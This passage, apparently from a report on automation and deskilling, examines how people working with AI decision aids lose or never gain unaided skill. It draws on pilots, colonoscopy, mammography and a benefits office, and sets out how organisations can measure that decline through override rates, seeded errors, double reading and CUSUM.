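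Manual control can also fade if practice is rare enough. In *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), 126 randomly chosen airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, did worse than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience. Pilots may not notice the decline. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study of 30 airline pilots who believed they were still highly skilled but flew five basic manoeuvres below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate.

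If decisions with AI are similar, the time since someone last handled a case alone is a better warning sign than their years in the job. After a year of relying on fraud warnings, a benefits officer can probably still read a payslip. The officer is more likely to forget how to investigate a claim from scratch, or to stop noticing when the warnings make no sense.

### Skills that trainees never acquire

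A trainee who has always worked with AI may never learn to do the job without it. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, calls this "never-skilling". Comparing performance before and after the AI was introduced can't detect it, because the trainee has no earlier performance on record.

Experiments outside medicine suggest that the risk is real. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 1,222 people worked on arithmetic or reading tasks. After 10 to 15 minutes, people who lost access to AI did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found that people's scores on logic puzzles with AI overestimated how well they would later do alone. An organisation therefore can't infer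 unaided skill from good results with AI.

The design of the AI also affects whether people keep their skills. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment in which school students with unrestricted AI did worse in mathematics once it was taken away, while a version that guided them largely avoided this harm. The paper also reports a fact-checking study in which people's accuracy on new items, measured just after they used AI, declined over several weeks. That study had no group without AI, so something else may have caused the decline.

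*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained in colonoscopy with AI later had better quality measures than those trained conventionally. But the study was retrospective and included only six doctors. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while they had AI, but after it was removed, their detection rate, adjusted for differences between patients, was about the same as at the start. No comparison group trained for the same period without AI, so it is unclear whether these doctors would have improved without it.

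The safest approach is to have trainees pass a test without the AI before they use it on real cases, and to keep their scores as a baseline. If an experienced officer's unaided score later falls, a refresher may restore it, but a trainee who has never passed needs to learn the skill from the beginning.

### Why a steady override rate can mislead

Most systems record how often people reject the AI's output, so the override rate is cheap to monitor. In this invented example it stays at 5% all year:

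| Per 1,000 claims | First quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors | 60 | 60 |
| Overrides | 50 | 50 |
| AI errors that officers caught | 40 | 20 |
| Correct outputs that officers overrode | 10 | 30 |
| Wrong final decisions | 30 | 70 |

The share of AI errors that officers caught fell from 67% to 33%. In the first quarter the officers halved the number of wrong decisions, but by the fourth the office would have made fewer wrong decisions by accepting every AI output. A manager who tracked only the override rate would not have noticed the decline.

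A low or falling rate is just as ambiguous. Suppose an update halves the AI's errors to 30 per 1,000, and officers still catch two-thirds of them and still override 10 correct outputs. They now override the AI on 30 claims instead of 50. The rate would also fall to 3% if officers had stopped reading the files and rejected only the most absurd warnings. The US radiologists in the study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues came to reject far fewer of the AI's flags, and which explanation was right could not be determined from years of records.

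The override rate is still useful as a warning sign. If it changes suddenly, or one officer's rate differs greatly from the others', someone should look at the claims behind it.

### Finding missed errors in live work

Blind double reading can find missed errors. A second officer decides a random sample of claims without seeing the AI's output or the first officer's decision, and a third settles any disagreement. The sample must include claims where the first officer agreed with the AI, since those contain the missed errors.

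Such samples have to be large. In the example, officers accepted the AI's output on 950 of every 1,000 claims. Of those 950, 20 were wrong in the first quarter and 40 in the fourth. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change, the office would need to double-read about 1,100 accepted claims each quarter. At ten minutes per claim, that would take over 180 hours.

Seeded errors are much more efficient because each one tests whether an officer catches a mistake. About 35 per quarter across the whole office would be enough to detect the same change, and they would take about six hours. Airport security already uses this method. Software inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, then displays a message to the screener that it was a test.

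An office should not put a false warning on a real person's claim, because an officer who believed it could harm that person. It can insert a fictitious claim instead and block any resulting payment or accusation from leaving the system. Staff should know that the office does this and whether the results can affect their pay or job, and they should learn the correct answer soon after each decision. Some work is unsuitable for tests inserted among live cases. Colonoscopy clinics, for example, should use recorded examinations, because a doctor should not have to deal with deliberately false alerts while examining a patient.

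Outcomes are the most important evidence, but they accumulate slowly. AuntMinnie's *AI mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study* describes a study that compared 21,630 screening mammograms from before AI was introduced with 24,520 from after. The researchers found no significant change in recalls or cancer detection. But if about 5 women in 1,000 had cancer, even a study this large could miss a fall in detection from 5 to 4 per 1,000.

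When an outcome is common, a clinic can check performance sooner with a cumulative sum (CUSUM), the method Okumura and colleagues used. If the target is to find adenomas in 25% of examinations, the clinic adds 0.25 to a running total after each examination without an adenoma and subtracts 0.75 after each one with an adenoma. The total shows no steady trend for a doctor who meets the target, but rises by about 5 per 100 examinations for a doctor whose rate has fallen to 20%. Chance typically moves the total by about 4 over 100 examinations and 8 over 400, so a drop from 25% to 20% becomes clear only after several hundred examinations. The clinic also has to check whether a change in its patients explains the drop.

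### When the model or the cases change

An update can make the AI more accurate while making its users less proficient. Suppose the old version gets 60 of 1,000 stored claims wrong and the new version gets 45 wrong, including 25 that the old version got right. Officers have learned to trust the AI on such claims. In 2019 Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed in experiments that this kind of update can make the human and AI together less accurate.

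If rerunning the stored claims shows that the system's errors have changed, officers should see examples of the new errors and then take a test that focuses on them. Until they pass, the office can keep the old version or have a second officer check the affected claims. If the update also changes the threshold or how the screen presents warnings, officers need to take the full test again.

The cases a system handles can change even when the system is not updated. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, because the pandemic had changed the hospital's patients and the system was producing too many false alerts. A more basic problem was that the system, made by the company Epic, was poor at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it. Sánchez cites an outside evaluation in which its area under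 the curve was 0.63. The area under the curve is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it, so random guessing would achieve 0.5.

When cases change, the organisation should first check the AI on recent cases with known answers. If the AI makes the same kinds of error but fraud has become rarer, officers may only need to know that 20 of every 100 flagged claims are now fraudulent, down from 35. If the AI has begun to fail on a new type of claim, the office should exclude that type until it has tested both the AI and the officers on it.

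### Practice without the AI and regular checks

Many experts, including van de Sande and colleagues and the transplant society, recommend regular work with the AI off. The idea is sensible, but there is little direct evidence for it. After AI was introduced, the Polish doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without it, and detection fell in those examinations. The Japanese centre divided its examinations similarly and saw no decline. Unaided work may help, but neither study shows how much is enough.

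Practicing without AI can also harm patients. Inexperienced doctors like the Norwegians who found more polyps with AI should do much of that practice on recorded cases or with a supervisor watching.

Staff also need to feel safe practising. According to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis*, many airlines discourage or forbid manual flying on ordinary flights, and pilots avoid it partly because they fear the flight-data system will record their deviations. An office that wants officers to work some claims unaided should keep the results out of their appraisals.

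Regular checks in a simulator or on stored cases can include failures that are too rare or dangerous to wait for in live work. US airline captains have simulator training or a proficiency check about every six months. British mammogram readers take a PERFORMS test twice a year and after each one receive individual feedback comparing them with all other readers, according to AuntMinnie's *AI on par with breast radiologists for reading test cases*. Simulators are more forgiving than real work, according to Halldale's report, and they can't fully reproduce fatigue or surprise. Live work therefore still needs monitoring after a good result.

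A regular check is most informative if it measures people both with and without the AI. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes how the eye-tracking study of mammogram readers did this with 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 false alarms. An organisation could have its readers assess part of a similar set with the AI and the rest without it. Readers whose unaided scores have fallen need practice in reading mammograms, while those whose unaided scores are steady but who miss more cancers when the AI is on need practice in disagreeing with it.

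Changes to the software may also help. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), giving people feedback on how they were using an AI assistant led them to take fewer answers from it. The researchers did not show that these people then had better unaided skills than people who never had the assistant.

### When people no longer add accuracy

By the fourth quarter of the example, officers and the AI together made 70 wrong decisions per 1,000 claims, compared with 60 for the AI alone. The office should first check whether officers have had enough time for each claim, and then retrain and retest them. If officers and the AI together still do worse than the AI alone, the office should change the configuration, as far as the law allows.

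Before doing so, it should make this comparison separately for each type of claim and account for how much harm each kind of error does. For example, officers might keep the claims where they have interviewed the claimant, while the AI decides those where they only read the same file as the AI.

Once the AI decides some claims, officers will get less practice on them, but the office will still need people who can handle those claims during an outage or on appeal. Haslbeck and Hoermann suggest moving pilots between long-haul and short-haul flights to keep up their manual flying skills. A benefits office could likewise rotate a few officers through appeals and unaided claims, and test them regularly on that work. The number of officers in this group should depend on how many claims could not wait if the AI were down for a week.
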